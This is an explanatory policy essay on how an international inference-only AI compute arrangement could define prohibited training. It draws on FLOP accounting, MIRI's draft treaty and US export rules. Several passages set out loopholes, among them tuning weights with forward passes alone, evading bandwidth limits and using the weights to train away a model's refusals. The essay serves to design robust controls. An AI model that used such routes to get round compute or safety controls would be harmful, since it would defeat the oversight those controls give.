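# What should count as prohibited training when shared AI compute is for inference only

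## Why an inference-only arrangement has to define training

An inference-only compute arrangement is an agreement under which a provider gives a recipient computing power ("compute") to run AI models but prohibits or limits its use for training them. The provider may be a state, a company or an international body. The recipient is a state or one of its institutions, such as a health ministry. Running a model, or inference, means giving it an input and getting an output, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Training creates a model or changes it later. The arrangement comes from proposals for international agreements on AI, which offer it as an incentive to sign.

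Sharing compute for inference only is one form of what Dennis and Manning, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, call benefit sharing: efforts to widen international access to AI's benefits. The clearest statement of the idea is in Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), which considers what the US government could offer other states in return for commitments on AI. Justen's options range from money and electricity grids to seats on advisory bodies. They also include compute, but he warns that a state could use American-supplied compute to build stronger models than America's. He suggests two ways to address this risk. The United States could share monitored compute that works only for running existing models, or compute with hardware controls that permit only certain training runs, such as those below a compute threshold or those that leave out certain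 types of data. His discussion is only a few sentences long, and he leaves open what would count as training in the monitored version and where the threshold would lie in the hardware version.

The recipient gets to run capable models at a scale it might not otherwise afford. The security of that gain depends on where the chips are. Justen points out that a provider can cut off remote access to a model at any time, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists espionage, price hikes and political interference among the hazards of relying on foreign data centres. Chips on the recipient's own soil are harder to withdraw and, for the same reason, harder to supervise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, prefers supervision, and its Technical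 Governance Team would attract states to a treaty by offering access to the coalition's own supervised clusters.

The provider gets promises from the recipient, and Justen's examples include ending certain high-risk AI development and not stealing the provider's models. The provider also wants to keep its lead, so it limits training. Justen distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the relative power of two states roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which changes it, though he admits that the boundary is fuzzy. Compute for running older models fits fairly comfortably under benefit sharing, but compute that the recipient can use to build its own frontier model does not.

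*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) needs to distinguish training from inference because its draft agreement would restrict the scale of training and keep current AI applications available. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) does not need this distinction, because it treats access to chips for both frontier training runs and large-scale inference as a key reason for states to take part.

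### How a model runs and how it learns

A language model is a program built around a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. To run the model, a computer cuts the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a row of numbers, and passes these rows through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results. The last layer produces a score for every token that might come next. This process is called the forward pass. Inference consists only of repeating the forward pass for each new token of the answer, and it doesn't change the weights.

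Training begins with the same forward pass. The training program then compares the model's prediction with the token that came next in the training text and expresses the error as a number. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and calculates, for every weight, how the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. An optimiser, the part of the program that updates the weights, then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating these steps over trillions of tokens turns initially meaningless outputs into meaningful ones.

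Training and inference require different amounts of computation, which engineers count in FLOP, single floating-point operations such as one multiplication or one addition. For a model with N weights, inference takes about 2N FLOP per token, because the forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which makes two calculations for each weight, one to find the weight's effect on the error and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass adds about 4N FLOP, and training takes about 6N FLOP per token in total.

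The training rule has even appeared in export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US Commerce Department rule of January that year, controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, and the Bureau had to tell exporters how to count the operations behind them. Its technical note takes a single layer in which every one of I inputs connects to every one of O outputs:

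- The layer has N = I × O weights.
- A forward pass takes N multiply-and-add steps, or 2N FLOP.
- A backward pass takes 2N such steps, or 4N FLOP.
- Each data point costs 6N FLOP, and a data set of D points costs 6ND.

With three inputs and two outputs there are six weights, and processing one data point takes 12 + 24 = 36 FLOP. The Bureau's figure is right for a layer inside a deep network, which is the case that matters, but a one-layer model needs only half of the backward pass because it has no earlier layer to pass the error back to. The arithmetic holds whether or not the rule is in force. The Bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and formally rescinded it with effect from 19 November 2026.

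Both counts are approximations. They leave out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. They also leave out the optimiser's operations, which are few because it updates the weights once per large batch of tokens. In models that use only some of their weights for any one token, N is the number of weights used for that token.

### One model, three activities

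Suppose a model with 70 billion weights is pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, and someone later fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, letting all the weights change. Pretraining is the first and usually largest training run, which sets the weights from a large general data set. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific body of text. The last column of the table gives the time that a single Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, would need at its rated speed of about 990 trillion operations a second. Real workloads run well below that speed.

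| Activity | Tokens | Count | FLOP | One H100 at rated speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | 1 million | 2N per token | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 minutes |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 100 million | 6N per token | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 12 hours |
| Pretraining | 15 trillion | 6N per token | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 200 years |

Pretraining takes 150,000 times as much compute as the fine-tune. The word "training" covers both.

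Fine-tuning can also take far less compute than inference, and pretraining far more. If the recipient uses the model for a public service with a million daily users, each using 5,000 tokens a day, the service needs 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day. The fine-tune takes as much compute as an hour and a half of that service, while pretraining takes as much as 25 years of it. A provider could keep the recipient from pretraining such a model by limiting the total compute it supplies, but a limit low enough to prevent the fine-tune would also stop the service.

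### Why the hardware does not draw the line

Most chips that run AI models can also train them, because the forward pass in training is the same computation as inference and the backward pass consists largely of the same operation, multiplying large tables of numbers. Sastry and colleagues note that training and inference at scale both need centralised, high-performance data centres, and that inference already took up most AI compute when they wrote. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification (2026) concludes from this overlap in hardware that, under a treaty, other states need a way to check a state's claim that it uses its chips only for inference.

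Companies do sell chips specialised for inference, and MIRI mentions Groq's and a design called Sohu. MIRI expects these chips to be inefficient at pretraining, if they work for it at all, but thinks a determined state might use them anyway. It has in mind a chip deliberately designed to prevent training, rather than one that happens to be bad at it.

Training and inference differ in how much the chips have to communicate. Chips that share a large training run must constantly exchange their results, while chips that serve separate users need to exchange much less. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore find limits on the bandwidth between chips a promising way to permit inference and block large training runs. They also find numerous drawbacks, and warn that the method is highly specific to the way developers currently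 pretrain models. Another problem for an inference-only arrangement is that a limit tight enough to disrupt a training run across thousands of chips may not affect fine-tuning on one or two servers.

So the agreement has to name the activities it forbids or allows. Export regulators have begun to write rules this way. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the US rule of November 2026 requires licences for chips bound for data centres that sell large amounts of remote compute to Chinese companies, but exempts compute that serves only "commercial recommender systems", software that ranks or suggests products and content to users. That exemption depends on what the system is for. An inference-only arrangement has to distinguish between things done to the same model on the same machines, which is harder.

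### What a provider may want to prevent

Read literally, "inference only" forbids changing any weight of any model. Few providers need a ban that broad, and how far they can narrow it depends on what they fear. The health ministry might ask, for example, to fine-tune the 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens of clinical notes in the national language, the 12-hour job in the table.

A provider may fear that the recipient will build a new frontier model. The most capable models tend to come from the largest training runs, and MIRI calls training compute a useful though imperfect proxy for capability. The natural definition of prohibited training is then any run above a set number of FLOP, which would allow the ministry's job without further review. Justen's compute threshold serves the aim of preventing a new frontier model. Such a threshold can miss narrow models that need little compute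 but still have dangerous capabilities, which Sastry and colleagues count among the limits of any compute-based rule.

The worry may instead be that the recipient will make an existing model stronger. A recipient who starts from published weights benefits from the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that someone else used to train them. Sastry and colleagues class fine-tuning and similar methods as enhancement, which typically needs much less compute than pretraining and still makes a model more capable. They report a concern that some unforeseen low-compute enhancement could change a model's abilities drastically. The size of the new run is therefore a poor guide to the result. The definition has to either add the new run's compute to all the compute already used on the model, or compare what the model can do before and after the run. Under the second option, the ministry may fine-tune the model if this brings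 no gain in the abilities the provider worries about, but somebody has to test for such gains.

Safeguards need separate treatment because a model can lose them without becoming more capable. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and Justen lists this training among the ways the United States could share a powerful model while keeping its risks down. But anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, and according to MIRI, no existing defence stops a determined attacker who has the weights. A FLOP threshold doesn't help, because removing the refusals takes only a modest number of chip-hours. The definition therefore has to cover any change to a protected model's weights, however small. This includes the ministry's job, although nobody there means harm, but the provider might still allow it on condition that it can retest the refusals afterwards. Banning such training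 on the shared compute probably does little to protect safeguards, since a recipient who has the weights and wants the refusals gone can find enough compute elsewhere. A provider with this worry does better to keep the weights, run the model itself and filter its outputs, an option Justen also describes.

Finally, a provider may want to withhold skill. Training requires people to prepare the data, write the code and operate the process, and Sastry and colleagues count this human capital as an input to AI alongside data, algorithms and compute. Engineers can learn much of this skill on small training runs. Justen names expertise as something the United States might share selectively, and he cites the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which spread civilian nuclear technology and may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft treaty goes further. Its members could not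 fund, host, supervise or teach research that leads towards superintelligence, wherever it took place.

A provider who applied this aim to all training would need the widest definition, one that covers even harmless practice runs on tiny models, and would refuse the ministry because the ministry's staff would learn from the job. That is hard to reconcile with what other advocates want from the bargain. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, make capacity-building one of their three pillars, alongside the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. ICT4Peace (2026) wants any binding agreement on extreme risks to come with help for countries in adapting open models, which often means training them. The ban would also fail to stop small practice runs, because they do not need a provider's data centre, and Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale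 compute out of their controls.

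## What makes a computation training

An agreement that forbids training needs a definition that the health ministry's engineers can apply before they start a job and an inspector can apply afterwards. The definition could use any of several features of ordinary fine-tuning. When the ministry fine-tunes its 70-billion-weight model on clinical notes, the program calculates how each weight affects the error, the weights change, the change lasts, the job produces an altered model, and the engineers intended to produce one. Other activities share only some of these features, so whether they count as training depends on which features the definition uses.

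### Five possible tests

Each feature yields a usable rule. A computation is training if:

- it ends with different weights from those it began with (the weights test);
- it runs a backward pass through a model (the gradient test);
- it leaves behind something that changes the model's answers in later sessions (the persistence test);
- it produces a new model or an altered version of an old one (the output test);
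- the people who run it are trying to develop a model (the purpose test).

The weights test, which counts a job as training if it changes a model's weights, covers pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whatever method the engineers use. It is also easy to apply to a file, because identical weights before and after a job show that the job did not alter that model. But the test also counts compressing a model to make it cheaper to run as training, since compression changes the weights. It does not cover learning numbers that are stored beside the model and leave its own weights unchanged, such as low-rank adapters, unless the drafter counts those numbers as weights.

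A backward pass suggests training but does not prove it. It produces the gradient, a list of numbers with one for each weight, which inference does not need. Auditors might run a backward pass to find out which words in a patient's record most influenced an answer, then discard the gradient without changing the model. Defining training by the backward pass would include their audit and exclude methods that tune weights without a backward pass.

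Persistence is closer to what most providers worry about, a lasting gain in what the recipient can do. The test counts a fine-tune as training but not a conversation that the service deletes at the end of the day. However, it also counts things that ministries routinely save, such as a standing instruction to answer in the national language or a folder of treatment guidelines that the model can search, because these change every later answer. It misses weight changes that a program makes for one task and then discards, which is one form of learning during use. It also misses a practice run whose product the engineers delete, although they keep the skill they gained.

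The output test is probably the closest to everyday speech, since most people would say that training makes a model. Its weakness is that it is hard to decide when a model has become a different one. The ministry could change every weight by a tiny amount, or leave the weights unchanged and store a small file of learned numbers alongside them, and the second option might alter the model's behaviour more. An inspector who arrives mid-run also has to judge an unfinished product.

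Only the purpose test covers work that supports training but consists entirely of inference. A recipient could have the provider's model write ten million worked answers on the shared chips, then train its own model on those answers in another building. The shared chips would run only forward passes. But no one can tell a computation's purpose from its arithmetic, and a project can have several purposes. The ministry might say truthfully that it is improving a patient service and, less credibly, that it is not developing a model. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the parties do not need to prove a purpose, because they assume that AI development aims at superintelligence if it is unauthorised and breaks the treaty's limits.

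### Tuning weights with forward passes alone

The gap in the gradient test would matter little if every practical way of tuning a model used a backward pass. That is no longer a safe assumption. A program that can only run a model and measure its error can still improve the weights, in three steps:

1. It picks a random direction, meaning a list of small changes, one for each weight.
2. It runs the model with the weights shifted in that direction, runs it again with the weights shifted the opposite way, and measures the error each time.
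3. It moves the weights towards the side with the lower error, and moves them further if the two errors differ more.

Take a model with only two weights, 2 and 5, and suppose the program picks the direction (+1, −1). It shifts the weights by 0.1 to (2.1, 4.9) and measures an error of 4.0. The opposite shift, to (1.9, 5.1), gives 4.4. The slope along this direction is therefore (4.0 − 4.4) / 0.2 = −2, so the error falls as the weights move forward. With a step size of 0.05, the program moves the weights by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 along the direction and arrives at (2.1, 4.9). Then it picks a new direction and starts again. In symbols, with weights w, direction z, shift ε, step size η and error L:

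g = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε, and then w becomes w − ηgz.

MeZO, a method from 2023, tunes language models using only forward passes. Each step takes two, or about 4N FLOP per token for a model with N weights, compared with 6N for ordinary training. Because a step tests only one random direction, it gives little information about how best to change billions of weights, and MeZO can need many more steps. But it uses less memory, because ordinary training must store intermediate results from every layer for the backward pass, while a program that runs only forward passes can discard them as it goes. Hardware with just enough memory to run a model therefore has nearly enough to tune it, so a provider may not be able to prevent training by supplying machines sized for inference.

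A recipient's lawyer could also argue about the word "gradient". The number g is an estimate of the slope in one direction, so it is unclear whether a ban on "computing gradients" would cover it. Banning "backward passes" instead would clearly allow the recipient to compute g, because the calculation doesn't use one.

Evolution strategies, a related family of methods, train a model using only a score of its performance. The program makes perhaps 30 randomly altered copies of the model, runs each copy on the same tasks, and scores the results. It then shifts the original weights towards the alterations that scored well, in proportion to their scores. The score can be anything a program can calculate, such as the share of correct answers, so these methods suit the kind of task for which developers now use reinforcement learning.

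*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of them, without first reducing the number of dimensions to search. Researchers had largely overlooked the method for language models because they believed it could not handle so many weights. Qiu and colleagues present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which they describe as the dominant approach to fine-tuning. The models were already pretrained, so the result is not evidence that a recipient could build a frontier model from scratch this way. But a provider worried about stronger or unsafeguarded versions of existing models wants to control fine-tuning.

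As an invented but plausible example, such a job on the ministry's machines might use 30 copies and 500 rounds, with 200 questions per copy in each round and 500 tokens a question. The 70-billion-weight model would then process 1.5 billion tokens. At 2N FLOP per token, that comes to 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is five times the compute of the ministry's ordinary fine-tune but only what its public service, with a million daily users, uses in about seven hours. Every operation on those tokens belongs to a forward pass. The chips also hardly need to communicate, because each can recreate a copy's random changes from a single starting number, called a seed, so they exchange only seeds and scores. The bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart find promising against large training runs would therefore do little to hinder this job.

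The job differs from inference in one respect, because the program repeatedly overwrites the model's weights, which a chatbot service has no reason to do. A definition based on changed weights covers the job without mentioning how the program chose the new values.

### The definition in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's Technical Governance Team took roughly this approach in Article II of its example treaty, which defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters (weights) "using gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Its examples are pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play (a model learns from contests with copies of itself), curriculum training (which typically moves from easy material to hard) and large searches over the settings of a training run, if those searches update the weights.

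The words "or other search" extend MIRI's definition to MeZO and evolution strategies. The verb "optimizes" narrows it, because a process that changes weights counts only if it searches for ones that do better by some measure. MIRI's definition is therefore a weights test with an added condition. The condition works somewhat like a purpose test, but an inspector can check it against the program's code, without asking what the staff intended.

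The definition of a training run has no minimum size. MIRI's definition of AI is also broad, covering computational systems that perform tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action, so a student who trains a spam filter on a laptop is carrying out a training run. This has no consequences under the treaty, because Scher and colleagues pair the definition with compute limits and require neither approval nor monitoring for small runs. An inference-only arrangement that copied the definition without the limits would prohibit training even the spam filter.

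MIRI counts any training of an AI created before the treaty takes effect as post-training, however large the training run. If a recipient trained an old published model on ten trillion new tokens, the run would resemble pretraining in cost, data and perhaps result, but MIRI would still class it as post-training. An arrangement that treated post-training more leniently than pretraining would have to handle this case separately.

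Article II separately defines the "methods used to create frontier models", such as model designs, training algorithms and ways of preparing data. MIRI includes post-training methods but excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Prompting would not be a training run anyway, because it optimises no weights. The exclusion matters more for techniques that resemble both prompting and training, because a recipient could argue that they do not change the trained model's parameters.

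Scher and colleagues write that monitoring starts with distinguishing inference on existing AIs from the training of new ones. Fine-tuning an existing model fits neither description, but Article II classifies it as training. Scher and colleagues also want inspectors to check that medium-scale training uses only approved methods, possibly from a whitelist, and would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research. A recipient that tuned a model with evolution strategies could therefore stay within its compute limit and still break the rules on methods. The check on methods is useful because, as they acknowledge, an innovation that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning operations would pose a major risk to their agreement.

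### Compression, averaging, prompts and search

Engineers routinely compress a model before deploying it, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The ministry's model fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it fills about 35 and fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program rounds each weight to the nearest one. If the permitted values are 0.02 apart, for example, a weight of 0.0637 becomes 0.06. Quantization therefore makes a lasting change to nearly every weight. Yet the ministry only wants to run the same model more cheaply, and scaling and rounding 70 billion weights takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, roughly as many as the model uses to process one token.

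Plain rounding isn't training under MIRI's definition, because the program doesn't search for better weights. Some compression methods do search, either by running sample texts through the model and choosing the rounded values that keep its outputs closest to the original's, or by training the compressed model further to recover lost accuracy. Article II, read strictly, covers both. A provider could permit the first by name, on condition that the aim is to reproduce the original model's outputs and that the sample texts serve no other purpose. Further training needs more caution, because the same procedure can teach the model new material.

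The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed compression in its 2025 rule on the export of model weights, which it has since rescinded. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), listed quantization beside fine-tuning as a "post-training technique" and kept foreign-produced models under control after either one. That makes sense if the aim is to stop people from evading a control on a model by shrinking it. The same wording would be a problem in a treaty like MIRI's, which defines post-training as a kind of training run, because quantizing a model would then count as training.

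Averaging takes even less compute relative to what it can achieve. Suppose one team has fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight model on clinical notes and another has fine-tuned the same original on the national language. A program can average each pair of corresponding weights, again using about as much compute as processing one token. The resulting model may have some of both skills. Averaging counts as training under every test except the gradient test, because the model is new and lasting and the ministry made it on purpose. Article II probably doesn't cover a plain average either, because averaging two numbers is not a search. But if the engineers try twenty different mixtures and keep the one that scores best, they are searching over weights and the definition applies. A provider that worries about new combinations of abilities has to name averaging in the agreement, because averaging uses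 too little compute to reach a threshold that counts only the new operation.

Prompt optimisation leaves the weights unchanged. A program writes many versions of an instruction, runs the model with each on a set of test cases, and keeps the version that gives the best answers. The product is text that anyone can read and edit. But if the ministry tries 1,000 instructions on 500 cases at 2,000 tokens a case, the model processes a billion tokens and uses 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than three times as much as the ministry's fine-tune. An agreement that permits prompting but forbids fine-tuning therefore permits the larger of the two computations. That is defensible if the provider fears altered weights, since a better instruction draws out what the model can already do and the provider can delete it immediately. A provider that fears any gain in practical ability has less reason to treat prompting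 and fine-tuning differently.

A learned prefix works like a prompt but is made with the method used in fine-tuning. A program directly adjusts the rows of numbers that a prompt becomes before the first layer, using a backward pass to find which changes help. With 20 rows of 8,192 numbers each, the ministry would store 163,840 numbers, about one for every 430,000 weights in the model, and place them in front of every question. The model's own weights never change. MIRI describes parameters as specifications of how information moves through a neural network, which might include the prefix, but a recipient could answer that the treaty exempts methods that don't change a trained model's parameters. Drafters would settle this by explicitly covering learned numbers wherever the recipient stores them.

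Adding documents to a search index is the easiest case, although it can change a model's answers a good deal. A program converts each treatment guideline into a list of numbers that represents its subject and stores the list with the text. When a doctor asks a question, the program finds the guidelines whose lists are closest to the question's and puts their text in the prompt. The conversion often runs a small model but doesn't change it. This would count as training under only one of the five tests, persistence, and a provider that adopted that test would have to license every update to the ministry's library.

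The table applies each test to these cases, with the ordinary fine-tune for comparison. The last column gives the most natural reading of MIRI's Article II.

| Activity | Weights | Gradient | Persistence | Output | Purpose | Article II |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tuning with forward passes alone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
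| Compression by plain rounding | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Compression with a search for the best values | Yes | Depends on method | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Plain average of two models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Learned prefix | No | Usually | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
| Prompt optimisation | No | Usually not | Yes | No | Arguable | No |
| Adding documents to a search index | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
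| Writing training data for another model | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tracing which words influenced an answer | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Requiring a computation to meet all five tests would exclude tuning that uses only forward passes, while requiring just one would count the audit and the document library as training. MIRI's approach does better than any single test, and a small change would improve it. Training would then mean any process that uses data or scores to choose a model's weights, or other learned numbers that steer the model, wherever the recipient stores them. This definition covers the prefix but not readable prompts, documents or plain rounding. It also doesn't cover the plain average or the writing of training data, so a provider that wanted to prohibit those would need to name them.

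### How US export rules treat training

American regulators have faced a version of this problem since companies abroad began renting chips they could not buy. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) told exporters that they might need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data-centre company. The warning applied if the exporters knew that the company would use the chips to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and that the training was for parties headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries, most of them under US arms embargoes. The warning also covered Americans who support such training in other ways, for example under a service contract.

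In a footnote, BIS explains training as feeding "large quantities of data" into a model while optimisation algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. Tuning a model with only forward passes fits this description, since an optimisation algorithm need not use gradients. Taking a plain average of two models does not fit, because it uses no data. BIS does not mention weights, so an automated prompt search over thousands of patient records fits almost as well as fine-tuning on the same records. It also does not define inference or say how much data counts as "large quantities". Fifteen trillion tokens must qualify, but the ministry's 100 million might or might not.

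Officials who decide on licences one at a time can tolerate that vagueness, but a recipient that could lose its whole supply of compute over one mistaken job would need a clearer standard. Another part of the statement suits an inference-only arrangement better. BIS treats a change in the use of chips as a transfer that may need authorisation, even if the chips stay in the same building. If a recipient breaks its promise, it will probably do so by switching machines it received for a chatbot service to training.

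BIS has since moved away from asking what the customer does. BIS (2026) says its November 2026 rule on rented chips is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to supply more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the other listed countries. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the limit is about 760 H100s.

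That amount of power triggers the requirement whether the customer trains models or runs them, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exception for commercial recommender systems does not help a chatbot operator, because BIS excludes from it any system that generates new content. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers remote access that middlemen use to train or supply models for customers in the listed countries. Because BIS lists training and supplying a model together, an exporter again does not need to tell them apart.

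Customers can still do a lot of training below the limit. At rated speed, 750 H100s could run the ministry's fine-tune in about a minute and pretrain the 70-billion-weight model in a little over three months. BIS regulates how much computing power certain companies can access and accepts that smaller customers will use theirs as they like.

BIS has also made it easier to prove what an exporter knew. If a data centre will not or cannot supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, as both WilmerHale and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) point out. A provider could make a purpose test workable in a similar way, by presuming that a job was training if the recipient refuses to explain it.

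The legal position may change again. The rule is interim, and its comment period ends on 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for all of it, because the agency used to advise that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, and Congress has not passed the bill that would extend its powers to remote access. The 2025 statement interprets older provisions, and its legal status alongside the new rule is uncertain. Direct sales follow separate rules. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review in January 2026.

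BIS counts chips, so it mostly avoids having to define training but also requires a licence for large-scale inference, the service that the provider in an inference-only arrangement has promised to supply.

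## Pretraining and full fine-tuning

An agreement that names prohibited activities instead of counting chips can start with frontier pretraining, which means building a new general model at roughly the scale of the strongest existing ones. The prohibition covers it whichever of the four aims the provider has. A provider that fears a new frontier model has to forbid it because this is how the recipient would make one. A provider that fears stronger versions of existing models has to forbid it too, because a recipient that can build a better model doesn't need to improve an old one. The safeguards in the provider's own models give no protection here, since a new model refuses only what the recipient trains it to refuse. Engineers who keep thousands of chips working on one run for months also learn things they couldn't learn from small runs.

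The recipient also keeps the trained model after the arrangement ends. A pretraining run produces a file of weights, which for the 70-billion-weight model fits on a portable drive. Even if the provider switches off the chips the next day, the recipient can run the model on other chips.

### The scale of frontier runs

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, estimated as of September 2026 that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The run used about 80 times as much compute as pretraining the 70-billion-weight example model, and it would take a single H100 16,000 years at its rated speed. Epoch also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

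Most of the training compute estimates are rough. For its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI calculates compute from the number of weights and the amount of data where the developer has disclosed them, or from the chips used and the length of the run. Where it has neither set of figures, it infers compute from test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

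| Model | Released | Estimated training FLOP | Epoch's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |

Epoch believes that training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP for several well-known models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gives no specific estimate. The list contains no model from 2026, but projecting fivefold growth from Grok 4 would put the largest run of mid-2026 at around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The totals may include post-training, so pretraining alone could have used less.

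Training compute figures leave out the experiments that come before the final run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but probably more compute to develop, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. This matters for a ban because a recipient could do the experiments on the shared chips and the final run somewhere else. Each experiment might be small enough to pass as harmless, so a provider that wants to prevent this has to ask what a series of small runs is for.

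A recipient with a modest supply of compute couldn't pretrain a frontier model. The ministry's public service needs about eight H100s at rated speed, which would take nearly 2,000 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. But if a hundred million people each used 500,000 tokens a day, as they might with AI agents working for them in the background, they would need 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. With fast enough connections between them, the chips that supplied this compute could complete Grok 4's run in about ten weeks. Limiting a recipient of that size to the compute it needs for inference therefore wouldn't prevent it from pretraining a frontier model.

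### Small specialised models

Weather services also use pretraining to build forecasting models, laboratories use it to build models of protein sequences, and broadcasters use it to build speech recognisers. They all start from random weights and a large body of data, as frontier developers do, but none of the resulting models competes with a frontier chatbot.

Pretraining runs differ enormously in how much compute they use. *EvoLM*, a 2025 study of how the stages of training affect one another, started from a language model with a billion weights, pretrained on 160 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that pretraining took 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the ministry's chatbot uses in about 33 hours. A speech or protein model of similar design, size and data would need about the same amount. A ban on all pretraining would forbid jobs half a million times smaller than Grok 4's.

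Some specialised models take a lot of compute to train. Epoch thinks the video generators Sora and Veo 2 probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts them in the same range as GPT-4. It found no publicly disclosed model above that level in biology, audio generation or game-playing, and it puts the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 below 10²³. An exemption for "specialised models" therefore needs a size limit, or it would cover some of the largest training runs in the world. It also needs to exclude some subjects, such as pathogens, where even a small model can be dangerous.

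MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* handles most of this by size, proposing that states prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The billion-weight model falls well below both thresholds and would need no special permission. MIRI invites exemptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, which would matter mainly to developers of large specialised models.

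### What "frontier" could be tied to

A fixed FLOP threshold is the simplest option. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late. Engineers can estimate a run's compute before they start. MIRI's upper threshold is about a five-hundredth of Grok 4's compute and somewhat below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for near-frontier open models such as DeepSeek-R1. It is deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

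Fixed compute thresholds become outdated quickly. Epoch AI counts Grok-3 as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that models below a fixed threshold also improve, because better algorithms and chips lower the cost of a given performance and let a given budget buy more. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

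MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Over the same period, the largest runs would grow 25-fold at Epoch's growth rate. A fixed compute limit would therefore let a recipient build more capable models over time, even as the limit shrank relative to the largest runs. A provider worried about dangerous abilities would have to lower the limit, but one that only wants to keep its lead could raise it.

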